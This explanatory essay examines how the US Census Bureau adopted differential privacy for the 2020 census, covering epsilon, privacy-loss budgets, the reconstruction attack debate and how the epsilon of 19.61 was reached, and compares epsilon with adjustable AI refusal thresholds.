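# The US census dispute over differential privacy and what it suggests for mandating adjustable AI safeguards

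## Differential privacy, epsilon and the law behind the census

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much published results can depend on any one person's data. The US Census Bureau, the federal agency that counts the country's population every ten years, used it to protect people's answers in the 2020 census. The Bureau added small random errors to its tables, and a published number called epsilon governed how large those errors were likely to be. The Bureau had to choose that number publicly and defend it, and data users, states and scholars fought over it for years. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department, banned the whole family of methods. AI developers also depend on protections whose strength somebody has to choose, and lawmakers have begun to require some of them.

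### What the census publishes

In 2020 the Bureau counted just over 331 million people and more than 140 million housing units. The state totals determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. The Bureau also publishes redistricting data, which states use to redraw voting districts. These data go down to the census block, the Bureau's smallest geographic unit, of which there are about 8 million. For each block, they show the number of residents, their race and ethnicity, how many are of voting age, how many live in places like prisons and dormitories, and how many housing units are occupied or vacant. Later files add age, sex and household relationships.

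The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* (2021), a handbook for data users, reports that the 2010 census products contained over 150 billion statistics, all computed from 1.9 billion confidential data points on 309 million people. The Bureau therefore published nearly eighty statistics for every data point it was trying to keep private.

The handbook explains the danger with two invented people. Bob is the only resident of his block, and on his form he reported "Some Other Race". Alice knows his address. If the Bureau published exact counts, she could look up the block and see his answer. If Bob had a neighbor who reported "White", Alice couldn't tell from the race table alone which answer was his. But she could still work it out if she knew Bob was an adult and could infer from the other tables that the "White" resident was a child. Larger blocks take more work, but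 the logic is the same. Each table constrains the records behind it, and a computer with enough constraints can often solve for the records, roughly the way a person fills in a sudoku.

Alice can also learn about Bob in ways that nobody counts as a breach. In 2010, 89.4 percent of Montana's respondents reported "White" alone, so if she knows only that Bob lives in Montana, she can usually guess his race correctly. Her guess would be just as accurate if Bob had never returned his form. Publishing any statistics allows guesses like this. The Bureau wanted to limit what Alice could learn from the inclusion of Bob's own record in the tables.

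### The definition, and one worked count

Differential privacy turns that distinction into a formula. Take two versions of the census file, identical except that one contains Bob's record and the other lacks it. Run the same randomized procedure on both. If every possible result is about equally likely either way, then nobody who sees the result can tell much about Bob's record, whatever else they know. Write *M* for the procedure, *D* and *D′* for the two files, and *S* for any set of possible results. The procedure is ε-differentially private if

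$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

for every such set and every pair of files that differ by one record, in both directions. Epsilon (ε) is a number from zero upward, and *e* is the constant 2.718. At ε = 0 the two probabilities must be equal, which gives complete protection and completely useless tables. As ε rises, the two probabilities can drift further apart.

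Nanayakkara and Hullman (2024), in *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy*, give the example of ε = 0.1. Since *e*<sup>0.1</sup> is about 1.1, including Alice in the data can make any particular published count at most about 1.1 times as likely as leaving her out. They also point out that differential privacy is a standard that a procedure can meet, whereas older approaches were specific processes for disguising data. Many different procedures satisfy the inequality.

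For a simple count, the textbook procedure adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. In a block with 30 people, adding or removing one person changes the true count by exactly one, so the curve needs a scale of 1/ε. The likelihood of drawing noise of size *x* is then proportional to *e*<sup>−ε|*x*|</sup>, which shrinks as the noise gets larger.

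To see that this works, suppose the published figure is 33. If Bob is in the data, the true count is 30 and the noise is +3. If he isn't, the true count is 29 and the noise is +4. Noise of +3 is exactly *e*<sup>ε</sup> times as likely as noise of +4. No other published figure can give a larger ratio, because the two true counts differ by at most one.

The standard deviation of this noise, the usual measure of its typical size, is √2/ε. For the block of 30 people:

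| ε | Largest ratio allowed (*e*<sup>ε</sup>) | Standard deviation of the noise | Where the noisy count falls 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | about 14 people | 0 to 60 |
| 1 | 2.7 | about 1.4 people | 27 to 33 |
| 4 | 55 | about 0.35 people | 29.25 to 30.75 |

At ε = 0.1, the block might look empty or twice its real size, making the figure too inaccurate for drawing a map. At ε = 4, the figure, rounded to a whole number, would be exactly right about 86 percent of the time. But the allowed ratio rises from 1.1 to 55, which is a very loose limit on what Bob's record can reveal.

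The size of the noise does not depend on an area's population. According to the Census Bureau, an area of 100 people is as likely to gain five extra people as an area of 100,000, so the noise distorts small counts proportionally more. Adding blocks together also reduces the relative error, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. Summing a hundred blocks of 30 people at ε = 1 increases the standard deviation of the noise tenfold, to 14, while the population grows a hundredfold, to 3,000.

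The Bureau's actual system was more complicated than this. It drew noise from a different distribution, which produces fewer extreme values, and then adjusted the noisy figures so that no block had a negative population and the counties in each state added up to the state's total. The Population Reference Bureau and Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance and the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2023) acknowledges that small counts tend to come out slightly too high and large ones can come out too low. This bias comes from the adjustments, since the noise itself is unbiased.

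### Why many tables share one budget

A single count is easy to protect, but every additional release reveals a little more, even when each looks harmless. Suppose the Bureau published the population of Bob's block ten times at ε = 0.1, with fresh noise each time. Each figure would typically be off by about 14, but anyone could average the ten and cut the typical error to about 4.5.

Under the inequality, if one release can shift the odds by a factor of *e*<sup>0.1</sup>, ten independent releases can shift them by a factor of *e*<sup>1</sup>, because the factors multiply and the epsilons therefore add. The total, called the privacy-loss budget, has to cover everything the agency publishes from the data. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), an expert review of the count, explains that an agency that wants to hold the total at ε while answering *k* questions can allot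 only about ε/*k* to each.

For the block of 30 people, a budget of 1 therefore allows one count with a standard deviation of 1.4, or ten counts with a standard deviation of 14 each. The Bureau could also divide the budget unevenly, allocating 0.91 to the total population and 0.01 to each of nine other counts. The standard deviation would then be about 1.6 people for the total and about 141 for each of the other counts, far more than the block's population.

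Counting the same person in more tables, or at more levels of geography, uses more of the privacy budget. Bob lives in a block, a county and a state, so a count at each level uses some of it. But he lives in only one block, so counting all 8 million blocks uses no more of the budget than counting his. The redistricting system worked with 2,016 categories of person in every block, or more than 16 billion cells, and it measured people at six levels from the nation down to the block. In the final split for the population tables, states got about 35 percent of the budget and blocks about 4 percent.

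The Population Reference Bureau and Census Bureau state that under a fixed total epsilon, more accuracy for one table means less for another. A city planner and a tribal government who both want better figures are competing for the same epsilon. The only way to satisfy both is to raise the total, which weakens the privacy guarantee for everybody. This is roughly what happened. The Bureau's total for the redistricting data ended up at 19.61, far above the values in the table.

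### What the law requires

Congress set none of these numbers. Section 9 of *Title 13* of the U.S. Code, the federal census law, forbids Commerce Department staff to publish anything by which a particular person's or establishment's data "can be identified". It specifies no method and no epsilon or other measure of risk. Under section 214, an employee who wrongfully discloses protected information faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both, according to the Census Bureau's *Title 13* page.

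But Title 13 also requires the Bureau to take the census and report its results, and a 1975 statute, Public Law 94-171, requires it to give the states data they can use for redistricting. Every useful statistic reveals something about the people it describes, so the Bureau can't eliminate the risk of disclosure and still meet these obligations.

*Towards a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* (Hawes, Brassell and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Bureau staff, shows how little the statute helps in deciding how much certainty about a person's answer counts as identifying them. Suppose an agency changed one detail in one person's record, published the rest unchanged, and warned readers that at least one record was false. Nobody could then be perfectly certain of anything in the file, but hardly anybody would call it confidential. Yet if 99.99999 percent certainty is a disclosure,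 it is unclear whether 95 percent is too, or even 50 percent. The paper concludes that there is typically no objective answer and that each agency has to interpret its own duty. That conclusion is candid, but it also shows where the Bureau was vulnerable. Any epsilon the Bureau picked would be its own reading of three words in a statute, and a critic could always offer a different one.

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, or DSEP, had the job of interpreting them. The Census Bureau created it in 2001, after a run of difficult cases before the Disclosure Review Board, the internal body that checks releases for confidentiality. According to the Bureau's *Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee* page, the deputy director chairs the committee, and the other members are twelve senior Bureau officials, including the heads of the main census and survey programs and the chief privacy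 officer, and two at-large members nominated by the chair. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the same arrangement, in which the Bureau writes its own confidentiality policies and Congress may examine whether they are good enough.

According to the Census Bureau, DSEP took advice from its advisory committees, the National Academies, the Department of Justice, tribal leaders and privacy advocates, among others. The handbook rightly describes the choice of budget as a policy decision, because an agency can calculate what ε = 4 permits but must still judge whether that is acceptable. Hawes and colleagues wrote in 2025 that authority over the balance "ultimately rests solely with the agency itself". In 2026, an administrative order from the Department of Commerce took much of that choice away.

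### Other methods, and what makes a safeguard adjustable

Since the statute names no method, the Bureau has used several over the decades. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), the order that ended the use of noise, defines two that remain legal. Coarsening means publishing less detail, for instance by rounding figures or grouping ages into ranges. Suppression means withholding some figures. Swapping, the Bureau's main method from 1990 to 2010, means exchanging the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere before making the tables. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) classes swapping as noise infusion, the general name for protecting data with random changes, so the ban covers it too.

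An invariant is a figure that the Bureau publishes as counted, without added noise. In 2020 the invariants included each state's total population and the number of housing units in each block. An invariant's epsilon is infinite, so the privacy guarantee doesn't cover it.

Nearly all of these methods have an adjustable setting. An agency that suppresses small counts can withhold everything up to 3 or everything under 10,000, and an agency that rounds can round to the nearest 10 or the nearest 10,000. Hawes and colleagues complain that people often blame a method for problems caused by its setting, and that they compare, for example, a very strict form of suppression with a very lax form of rounding. The complaint is fair, and it applies well beyond statistics. An adjustable safeguard is a protective measure with a setting that somebody can make stronger or weaker, where stronger protection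 means less usefulness. Epsilon is one such setting. Another is the refusal threshold of an AI system, the score above which the system declines or blocks a request as harmful.

The limit that epsilon sets follows from a proof. It holds against attackers with unlimited computing power and any amount of outside information, even if they use methods that nobody has invented yet. The loss of accuracy is also partly knowable in advance, because the agency can publish the exact distribution of the noise. For most other safeguards, people learn what a setting does by testing it. A statistical agency can attack its own tables and count how many people it identifies. But a low count, as Hawes and colleagues warn, shows only that the risk is low against that particular attack, under the assumptions of the test, at the time of the test. Similarly, if an AI developer runs a thousand harmful requests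 past a filter and it stops 950, the 95 percent rate describes only those requests, and somebody who words a request differently may get through every time.

The proof covers only what the procedure adds noise to, which excludes the invariants, and it assumes the code is correct. It limits how much the results can depend on a person's record, which isn't the same as limiting the chance that somebody comes to harm. At large values of epsilon this limit may guarantee very little, and the National Academies note that the actual protection is harder to know at settings as high as the Bureau's.

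Still, the difference matters to anyone drafting a law. A rule that caps epsilon at 1 is nearly complete once the drafters specify which publications count toward the total. But a requirement that a filter stop 95 percent of harmful requests has no definite meaning until someone decides which requests go into the test, who writes them, and how often they change.

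## Replacing a secret setting with a public one

Before 2020, the Census Bureau protected privacy by swapping records between households. The share of households swapped was adjustable, as epsilon is, but the Bureau kept it secret, so nobody outside the Bureau could tell whether it was too high or too low.

### How swapping worked

John Abowd, who became the Bureau's chief scientist in 2016, explained the method in a court filing, the *Declaration of John M. Abowd* (2021). Staff first identified the households that would be easiest to recognize, typically those in small blocks whose members differed from their neighbors. Nearly every household could be selected, but these were more likely to be. The Bureau then exchanged each selected household's records with those of a nearby household that had the same number of people and the same number of adults. If Bob lived alone and his record was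 exchanged, the tables for his block would still have counted one adult in his place, but with the race and age of someone who lived elsewhere. Each block's total and voting-age populations therefore stayed exactly as counted, while everything else could change.

Abowd listed swapping rates among the Bureau's "most tightly guarded secrets". The Bureau hid them because an attacker who knew that only one household in fifty had been swapped could trust almost any record they found. But it also hid how much swapping distorted the data, telling users in a 2021 newsletter, *Assessing the Reliability and Variability of the TopDown Algorithm for Redistricting Data*, that both the settings and their effect on accuracy had to stay confidential. Even its public tests of the new system had to use the swapped 2010 figures as the benchmark. A town that suspected swapping had hidden part of its minority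 population had no way to check.

*Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Powazek, 2018) describes disclosure avoidance as having had "aspects of the black arts". Even inside the Bureau, only a small group of specialists knew the techniques and settings, and the rest of the agency trusted that the process made dangerous data safe.

Swapping distorted the 2010 data slightly overall but substantially in small places. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) compared the swapped file with the original answers. The two matched on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity for 96.4 percent of people, but for only 74 percent of those in blocks with fewer than ten residents.

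Doubts about swapping began before the 2010 count was finished. In January 2010, the chair of the Disclosure Review Board warned DSEP, the committee in charge of confidentiality policy, that blocks were getting emptier. In North Dakota, 40 percent of blocks had only one household. DSEP agreed that the problem deserved attention in planning for 2020, and in 2015 the Bureau set up a team to find out whether its protections still worked.

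### The reconstruction experiment

The team mainly targeted an inconsistency in the Bureau's rules. In 2010 the Bureau released individual records only as a 10 percent sample, which identified only areas with at least 100,000 people. Yet it released detailed tables even for blocks with one resident, because it considered tables safer than records. If an attacker could turn the tables back into records, the stricter rules for releasing records would give no protection.

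Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the 180 sets of tables from the 2010 census. The 34 sets contained about 5 billion of the 150 billion published statistics. Some tables gave counts for blocks. Others covered tracts, which are larger areas, and gave more detail on age. For each block, the researchers treated the number of residents with each combination of sex, age, race and ethnicity as an unknown whole number. Each published count was the sum of some of these unknowns, so it could be written as an equation. The researchers then used Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, to search for whole numbers that satisfied all the equations.

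The census tables for one block in Jefferson County, Alabama, listed 16 residents, of whom 4 were White, 12 were Black and none were Hispanic. They listed one man aged 67 to 69, and a separate table of White residents by age and sex also listed one, so he was White and not Hispanic. The same kind of reasoning determined the other 15 records, and no other set of 16 people fitted the tables. A neighbor who knew the man's name, address and age could have learned the race and ethnicity in his census record.

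Muralidhar (2022) argued in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fitted the tables, each attaching different identities to the records, so the Bureau's single reconstruction proved little. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating the largest share of records that could differ between any two reconstructions of a block. That share was zero in 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, and at most 20.1 percent across the whole country. Muralidhar's objection therefore fails for those 97 million people and has limited force for the rest. An attacker could run the same calculation on public tables and learn which blocks they had reconstructed exactly.

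The reconstructed records had no names, so the researchers took names from files that the Bureau had bought from four commercial data companies between 2009 and 2011. These files also contained addresses, sex and birth dates. When a reconstructed record and a commercial record agreed on block, sex and age, the researchers attached the reconstructed race and ethnicity to the name, which produced 166 million suspected matches. They then checked each match against the confidential census answers, which a real attacker could not do, and confirmed 68.5 million, or 41 percent.

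Only 37 percent of the records in the commercial files agreed with the census on a person's block, sex and age group. The researchers therefore repeated the exercise with names, blocks, sexes and ages from the census itself, to represent an attacker with excellent information. They confirmed 208.5 million matches.

These figures are higher than the ones the Bureau used during the dispute, which came from an earlier version of the experiment:

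| | Early version, as reported in 2021 | Full paper by Abowd and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records that agree with the original answers, by exact year of age | 46.48% | 46.6% |
| Confirmed matches using commercial files | 52 million | 68.5 million |
| Confirmed matches using the best possible outside data | 179 million | 208.5 million |

The full paper also reports 91.9 percent agreement when age only has to fall in the right group, such as 30 to 34. Most of the apparent jump from 46 to 92 percent comes from this looser test. The test is still reasonable, because an age group is often enough to single somebody out on a small block.

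### Could chance explain the matches?

Abowd told the court that the early results were "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming". Steven Ruggles, who runs a University of Minnesota service that supplies census data to researchers, thought they were mostly luck. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected that the Bureau had never compared its success with random guessing.

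Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper calculated for themselves how well random guessing would do. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people drawn at random from the national distribution of age and sex, then drew 10,000 new combinations of age and sex and looked for each one in every block. They found a match 52.6 percent of the time. Most blocks are racially homogeneous, so assigning everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would be right 77.8 percent of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9 percent, not far below the Bureau's match rate of 46.48 percent. They also noticed that the Bureau's match rate was three times as high in large blocks as in small ones, although reconstruction should work best in small blocks. Chance matches are more common in large blocks because there are more people to match.

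The simulation exaggerates how many matches chance can produce, because it allowed two invented 40-year-old women to match the same real 40-year-old woman, while the Bureau let each person match only once. Ruggles and Van Riper also conceded that anyone could rearrange one published table into individual records with near-perfect accuracy, using age groups instead of exact ages. They disputed the reconstruction largely over exact ages.

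Still, a better test supported their main point. Abowd and colleagues compared their attack with a guesser who assigns everyone the most common race and ethnicity on the block. Using the commercial files, the guesser got 76.3 million people right, nearly 8 million more than the attack. Francis (2022) had made a similar argument in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, adding that the Bureau intends its tables to reveal a block's majority race. So the totals of 52 million and 179 million, which the Bureau had presented in court as the size of the problem, were a bad measure of it.

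The Bureau's better reply concerns people who differ from their neighbors. Suppose a block has nine White residents and one Asian resident. The guesser is right about the nine White residents and always wrong about the tenth person. An attacker who gets the tenth person right must have learned it from that person's own record, because the tables would show no Asian resident if that person had not returned the form. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An in-depth examination of requirements for disclosure risk assessment*, defended this kind of comparison, with and without a person's data, as the best available way to judge risk, though they concluded that no measure satisfies every reasonable requirement.

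Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at the most exposed people. These were residents of exactly solved blocks who were the only person of their sex and age group there, and whose race or ethnicity was not the block's most common one. When the attack matched such a person to a name in the commercial files, it gave the right race and ethnicity 95.4 percent of the time. Chance cannot explain that accuracy, because the majority guesser was right 3.3 percent of the time and a guesser who chose in proportion to the block's racial mix was right 20.9 percent of the time.

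Only about 3.4 million people fell into this most exposed group, though. The attack correctly labeled about 560,000 of them using the commercial files, and 2.3 million using the best possible outside data. Swapping seems to have protected more than a quarter of the group from the attack, since their records no longer appeared on their own blocks.

An attack that is possible may still not be worth attempting. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, reports that nobody outside the Bureau is known to have revealed an identified person's answers from the decennial census. Ruggles and Van Riper add that race and age are not very sensitive and are often available from sources like voter registration. Ruggles also argued, in an online reply to a critic, that a private investigator would give up after discovering that most of the reconstructed data were wrong. That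 argument is weak because the investigator could pick out the blocks that were solved exactly. The point about sensitivity is stronger. Abowd and colleagues answer that similar attacks might reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more tenants than a lease allows, but their experiment tested only race and ethnicity.

Abowd argued that an agency should not wait for a breach before fixing a known weakness, which seems right for data that nobody can withdraw once published. But this argument only justifies replacing the 2010 version of swapping. Justifying differential privacy also requires showing that it was better than the other possible replacements.

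### Stronger swapping and suppression

The U.S. Census Bureau presented a comparison in May 2021, summarized in *Preliminary Research into Alternatives and Supplements to Differential Privacy*. Researchers applied older methods to the 2010 data to see how much protection and accuracy each would give.

Suppression quickly proved unworkable. Under the rules from 1980, the Bureau would have withheld more than 84 percent of the tables showing the race of voting-age residents, and more than 87 percent of those that also covered Hispanic origin. States can't draw legal voting districts without these figures. The Bureau would also have had to withhold further figures, because a reader can often recover a missing number by subtracting the published ones from a total.

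The researchers tested swapping rates from 5 to 50 percent of housing units. In the harshest version, they also changed the size of half the households and moved many records to more distant areas. The Bureau reported that this version barely reduced the number of matches and made the data less accurate than the latest version of the new system. Ruggles and Van Riper argued that if replacing half the population hardly changes the match rate, most of the matches must have been luck.

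The later figures from Abowd and colleagues settle part of this disagreement, because they separate the most exposed people from everyone else:

| Protection applied to the 2010 answers | Reconstructed records that agree with the original answers, by age group | Matches to the most exposed people with the right race and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping as used in 2010 | 91.9% | 95.4% |
| Swapping 5% of housing units | 91.1% | 98.2% |
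| Swapping 50% of housing units | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| The 2020 system, with differential privacy | 36.6% | 21.7% |

Swapping half the country's housing units helped, but an attacker's guesses would still have been right about three times in four. With the 2020 system, the attacker did about as well as someone guessing from the block's racial mix. The 50 percent swap was also far less accurate than the 2020 system on most statistics.

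The real 2010 procedure, however, concentrated on vulnerable households in small blocks, while the experiment swapped 5 percent of units at random and so protected exposed people less well. A heavier swap aimed at the same households might have done better than anything in the table. Abowd told the court that differential privacy would always give more accurate data than the older methods at any chosen level of confidentiality. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that differential privacy beat the versions of those methods that the Bureau tried.

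DSEP made its preliminary decision for differential privacy in May 2017. According to Abowd and colleagues, the Bureau committed itself in 2018 based on the reconstruction results alone, before it had shown that anyone could attach names to the records. The Bureau presented its comparison of alternatives only days before DSEP chose the final epsilon. It warned that going back to an older method would take at least six months, and states were expecting their redistricting data by mid-August.

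Muralidhar and Ruggles later called this an escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing decision because one has already committed to it. In their account, the Bureau overstated the risk from the 2010 tables, promised a new method, and then pressed on when trial data proved inaccurate. The dates give the charge some support, since by May 2021 the Bureau could hardly have acted on a result that favored swapping. But the charge also depends on the original decision having been a mistake, and the later evidence on exposed minorities suggests that the Bureau was right to distrust its 2010 protections, even if it became certain too early. The Bureau had also asked JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, to review the risk, and JASON agreed with the Bureau's findings.

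### What happened once the setting was public

In July 2018 the Bureau published a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, asking which census data people used and at what level of geography. It did not tell them that it was planning a new system in which making one table more accurate would make another less so. According to a March 2021 essay by an ethnographer and a historian for the Knight First Amendment Institute, users replied that they needed all of the data and that it had to be accurate. This answer was nearly useless for deciding how to divide a fixed privacy-loss budget among tables. In August 2018, Abowd announced on a government blog that the Bureau would modernize its protections, but he did not make the trade-off clear either.

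Abowd expected openness to reassure people. Differential privacy doesn't depend on secrecy, so the Bureau could publish its code and settings, and anyone could check that nobody had manipulated the figures for partisan ends, which swapping had never allowed. But according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, each disclosure made matters worse. The Bureau released code that demographers didn't know how to use. It then released 2010 data processed by an early version of the system, and users found bugs and large differences from the figures they knew. When Abowd pointed out that the older protections had distorted the data too, some users were horrified and others refused to believe it. Ruggles organized letters signed by thousands of scholars and took the case to journalists and policymakers.

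The distrust had other causes besides openness. The Trump administration was trying to add a citizenship question to the census during the same period, and the pandemic then disrupted the count. Most users of the 2000 and 2010 data had not known how the Bureau altered the figures, as Garfinkel and colleagues observed. Because the Bureau published the setting for 2020, users could calculate the error that the noise introduced, and a city or a research group could argue for a smaller error in its own tables. The Bureau had left the choice of epsilon to policymakers, but Garfinkel and colleagues admitted that policymakers would find very little guidance in the research literature on how to choose it.

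## How epsilon was set, 2019 to 2021

DSEP, the committee of senior officials who had to choose epsilon for the census, had already chosen one for an earlier data product. Garfinkel and colleagues described the process in 2018 without naming the product. A specialist drew graphs of the accuracy that each value of epsilon would allow. The committee picked a value that gave enough accuracy and then tripled it, so that researchers could publish several more sets of figures from the same data without requesting more privacy budget. The result was far higher than the values "much less than one" that the inventors of differential privacy had envisioned.

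Setting aside some budget for later releases is sensible. Tripling epsilon for convenience is harder to defend, since it meant that nobody had to ask, at each later release, whether the new figures were worth the lost privacy. The committee had also started from the accuracy it wanted and accepted the resulting epsilon, as it would again for the census.

### The first demonstration data

On September 12, 2019, DSEP chose an epsilon for the first demonstration data. The Bureau made these data by running the 2010 census answers through the new system, so users could compare the results with the 2010 tables they already knew. The Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) gives the total as 6.0, with 4.0 for tables about people and 2.0 for tables about housing and households. The Bureau wrote that its goal was the lowest epsilon that would support users' legitimate needs. It also warned that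 the number applied only to the demonstration and that DSEP would choose the real one later.

The memorandum's only invariants were state populations and each block's number of housing units and of group quarters, such as prisons and dormitories. The bureau would now add noise to each block's total population, voting-age population and number of occupied homes, all of which had been exact in 2010. People who had treated block populations as exact for decades would see some that were plainly wrong at any epsilon the committee was likely to choose.

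The Bureau released the data in October 2019, and users soon found errors too lopsided to be random. *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens* (Abdu, Chambers and colleagues, 2024), a study of the Bureau's public documents, reports that a workshop with data users exposed what the Bureau called "unacceptable and problematic data biases and distortions".

These errors came from the step that removed negative counts after the noise was added. The Bureau's software builds tables from records of individual people, so no count can be negative. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of cells, or combinations of block and type of person, at nearly 12 billion, excluding blocks where nobody could live. With 331 million people to place, at least 97 percent of those cells must be empty before noise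 is added. Noise is as likely to push an empty cell below zero as above it, so raising the negative counts to zero while keeping the positive ones adds people to empty cells on average. Because the state's total is fixed, the system has to take those people from fuller cells. This moves people in the data from crowded places to sparse ones and from common categories to rare ones.

The Bureau spent 2020 repairing this step and released three more sets of demonstration data, in May, September and November. It kept the privacy-loss budget roughly constant so that any improvement had to come from the algorithm. It later reported that all four releases used a budget of 4.0 for persons and 0.5 for housing, but the memorandum gives 2.0 for housing.

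Users complained that the November files were still too inaccurate for some of their most important tables. *New DAS Phase*, a Census Bureau newsletter from early 2021, assured them that the remaining error came from the fixed budget and that future data would not be held to it.

Keeping the budget fixed made sense as engineering, but it was a poor way to show users what to expect. The memorandum had promised them an accurate demonstration so they could judge whether the data would meet their needs. Eighteen months later, the Bureau told them it had tuned those releases for privacy and that the final epsilon would be much higher. By then, many users had judged differential privacy by a setting the Bureau did not expect to use.

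### How the TopDown Algorithm divides the budget

The TopDown Algorithm, the program that added the noise, works down through six levels: the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups (clusters of neighboring blocks) and blocks. At each level it adds noise to a set of counts from the confidential data, such as the total population or the number of people of each race and ethnicity. It then searches for non-negative whole numbers that fit the noisy counts as closely as possible. At the national level this produces one table of 2,016 categories of person. The algorithm does the same for the states, but requires their tables to add up to the national one, and continues in this way down to the blocks. It then writes one artificial record for each person counted, and the Bureau's ordinary software makes the published tables from those records.

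The Bureau had to give every count at every level a share of the budget. It tracked the budget internally in a related unit called rho, which suits the kind of noise it used, and converted the total to epsilon for the public. Measured in rho, halving a count's share multiplies its typical error by about 1.4, and cutting the share to a quarter doubles the error.

Abowd and Hawes point out in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) that it would have been simpler to add noise only to blocks and sum them. But the errors accumulate. Suppose a county has 2,500 blocks and each block's population is typically off by 5. Many of the errors cancel, but the county's total will still typically be off by 250. If the Bureau instead splits the budget evenly between the blocks and the county, each block's population and the county's total will typically be off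 by about 7.

How unevenly to split the privacy budget depends on whose figures matter most. Suppose counties and blocks share 40 units. Giving counties 36 and blocks 4, rather than the reverse, cuts the error in county figures to a third and triples the error in block figures. The published epsilon is the same either way, so people who argue only about the total miss most of what a particular user will experience.

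Abowd and colleagues describe a real case of this conflict. People who draw voting districts need the race, ethnicity and voting age of residents in areas that do not exist yet, because they assemble the districts from blocks afterwards. They benefit when the Bureau allocates more of the privacy budget to blocks, block groups and detailed race categories. The demographers who update population estimates each year need the total population of about 85,000 existing places, plus some 2,000 figures by age, sex and race for each county. They benefit when more of the budget goes to counties and tracts, and to age instead of race. Both uses are official, and neither group was unreasonable.

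Geography caused a further problem, which a larger privacy budget could only partly solve. The boundaries of many cities, townships and reservations cut across tracts and block groups, so the Bureau has to calculate their figures by adding up blocks and any larger units that fit inside. It calls these areas "off-spine". Two towns of the same size could get quite different errors because of where their boundaries ran. The Bureau redrew the geographic units used inside the algorithm to fit such places better. This used no extra epsilon, but it could move the error elsewhere. In the April 2021 version, the official block groups themselves became off-spine.

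### A target for redistricting

The Bureau needed to know how people would use the data before it could decide how much accuracy was enough. It asked redistricting experts and civil rights organizations, then the Department of Justice, which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The department supplied sample cases, including 20 districting plans from places with a history of racial discrimination in voting.

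The Census Bureau's *Meeting Redistricting Data Requirements*, another newsletter from early 2021, sets out the resulting target. In any area with at least 500 people, the published share of the largest racial or ethnic group should be within five percentage points of the counted share at least 95 percent of the time. In a town of 500 whose largest group is 200 Black residents, or 40 percent, the published share should fall between 35 and 45 percent. The target allows about one such town in twenty to fall outside that range.

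The figure of 500 came from how local governments draw districts. The U.S. Census Bureau explained that most redistricting happens in jurisdictions of 2,500 people or fewer. If a jurisdiction of 2,500 is divided into four or five districts, each has between 500 and 625 people, and a town with only 500 residents is unlikely to be divided. The Bureau could not test districts that did not exist yet, so it used block groups, towns and townships as stand-ins.

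The Bureau focused on the largest group because a claim under the Voting Rights Act generally depends on whether a minority is large and geographically concentrated enough to elect its preferred candidate. But it conceded that a group could be the second largest in several neighboring block groups and still form the basis of a district. The target didn't limit errors for second-largest groups, or for any area with fewer than 500 people.

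The accuracy target was also easy to misread. In its newsletter, the Bureau used the example of a block group of 10,000 people in Lawrenceville, Georgia, with 4,475 non-Hispanic Black residents. It said the new count of those residents should be within 5 percent of the old one, which allows an error of about 224 people. The formal target of five percentage points allows an error of about 500. Because the Bureau's own staff had confused the two, a county official reading the newsletter had little chance of knowing which one applied.

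Still, the target was an improvement on asking people what data they wanted, because it specified a use, a minimum size and a testable definition of failure. It also reversed the usual approach to differential privacy. Abowd and colleagues write that designers normally fix the privacy loss and then look for the most accurate results it permits, whereas DSEP generally fixed a minimum accuracy and asked for the smallest privacy loss that would reach it. Epsilon therefore depended on the accuracy target and, as far as the committee's published instructions show, had no upper limit.

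### From 12.2 to 19.61

The Bureau ran the system more than 600 times on the 2010 data, varying the total budget and how it was divided. DSEP then chose an epsilon of 10.3 for persons and 1.9 for housing, a total of 12.2, for a new set of demonstration data. The Bureau first disclosed these numbers on April 13, 2021, in a court declaration defending against a lawsuit by Alabama. The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) told users that the new settings would "fully satisfy" the accuracy target.

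The Bureau also compared the noise with the errors that any census makes by missing people or counting them twice. It estimated that those errors had left the average county's 2010 population uncertain by 960 people, while the new noise changed it by only 5. For the average block, the figures were 6 and 3. The comparison is persuasive for counties but much less so for blocks, where the noise adds an error half as large as the existing one. It also covers only total population, while many of the complaints were about race and ethnicity.

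This time the Bureau released two versions of the demonstration data, one at the old budget and one at the new, so that users could see the effect of the extra epsilon. Users had about four weeks to respond. They could compare the new figures only with the published 2010 tables, which swapping had already altered. In that comparison, the smallest block groups to meet the standard had 550 to 599 residents, slightly above the promised 500. The smallest towns and townships to meet it had 350 to 399. The Bureau tuned the system against the unswapped answers, so it may well have met the target in full, as it claimed, but nobody outside the Bureau could check.

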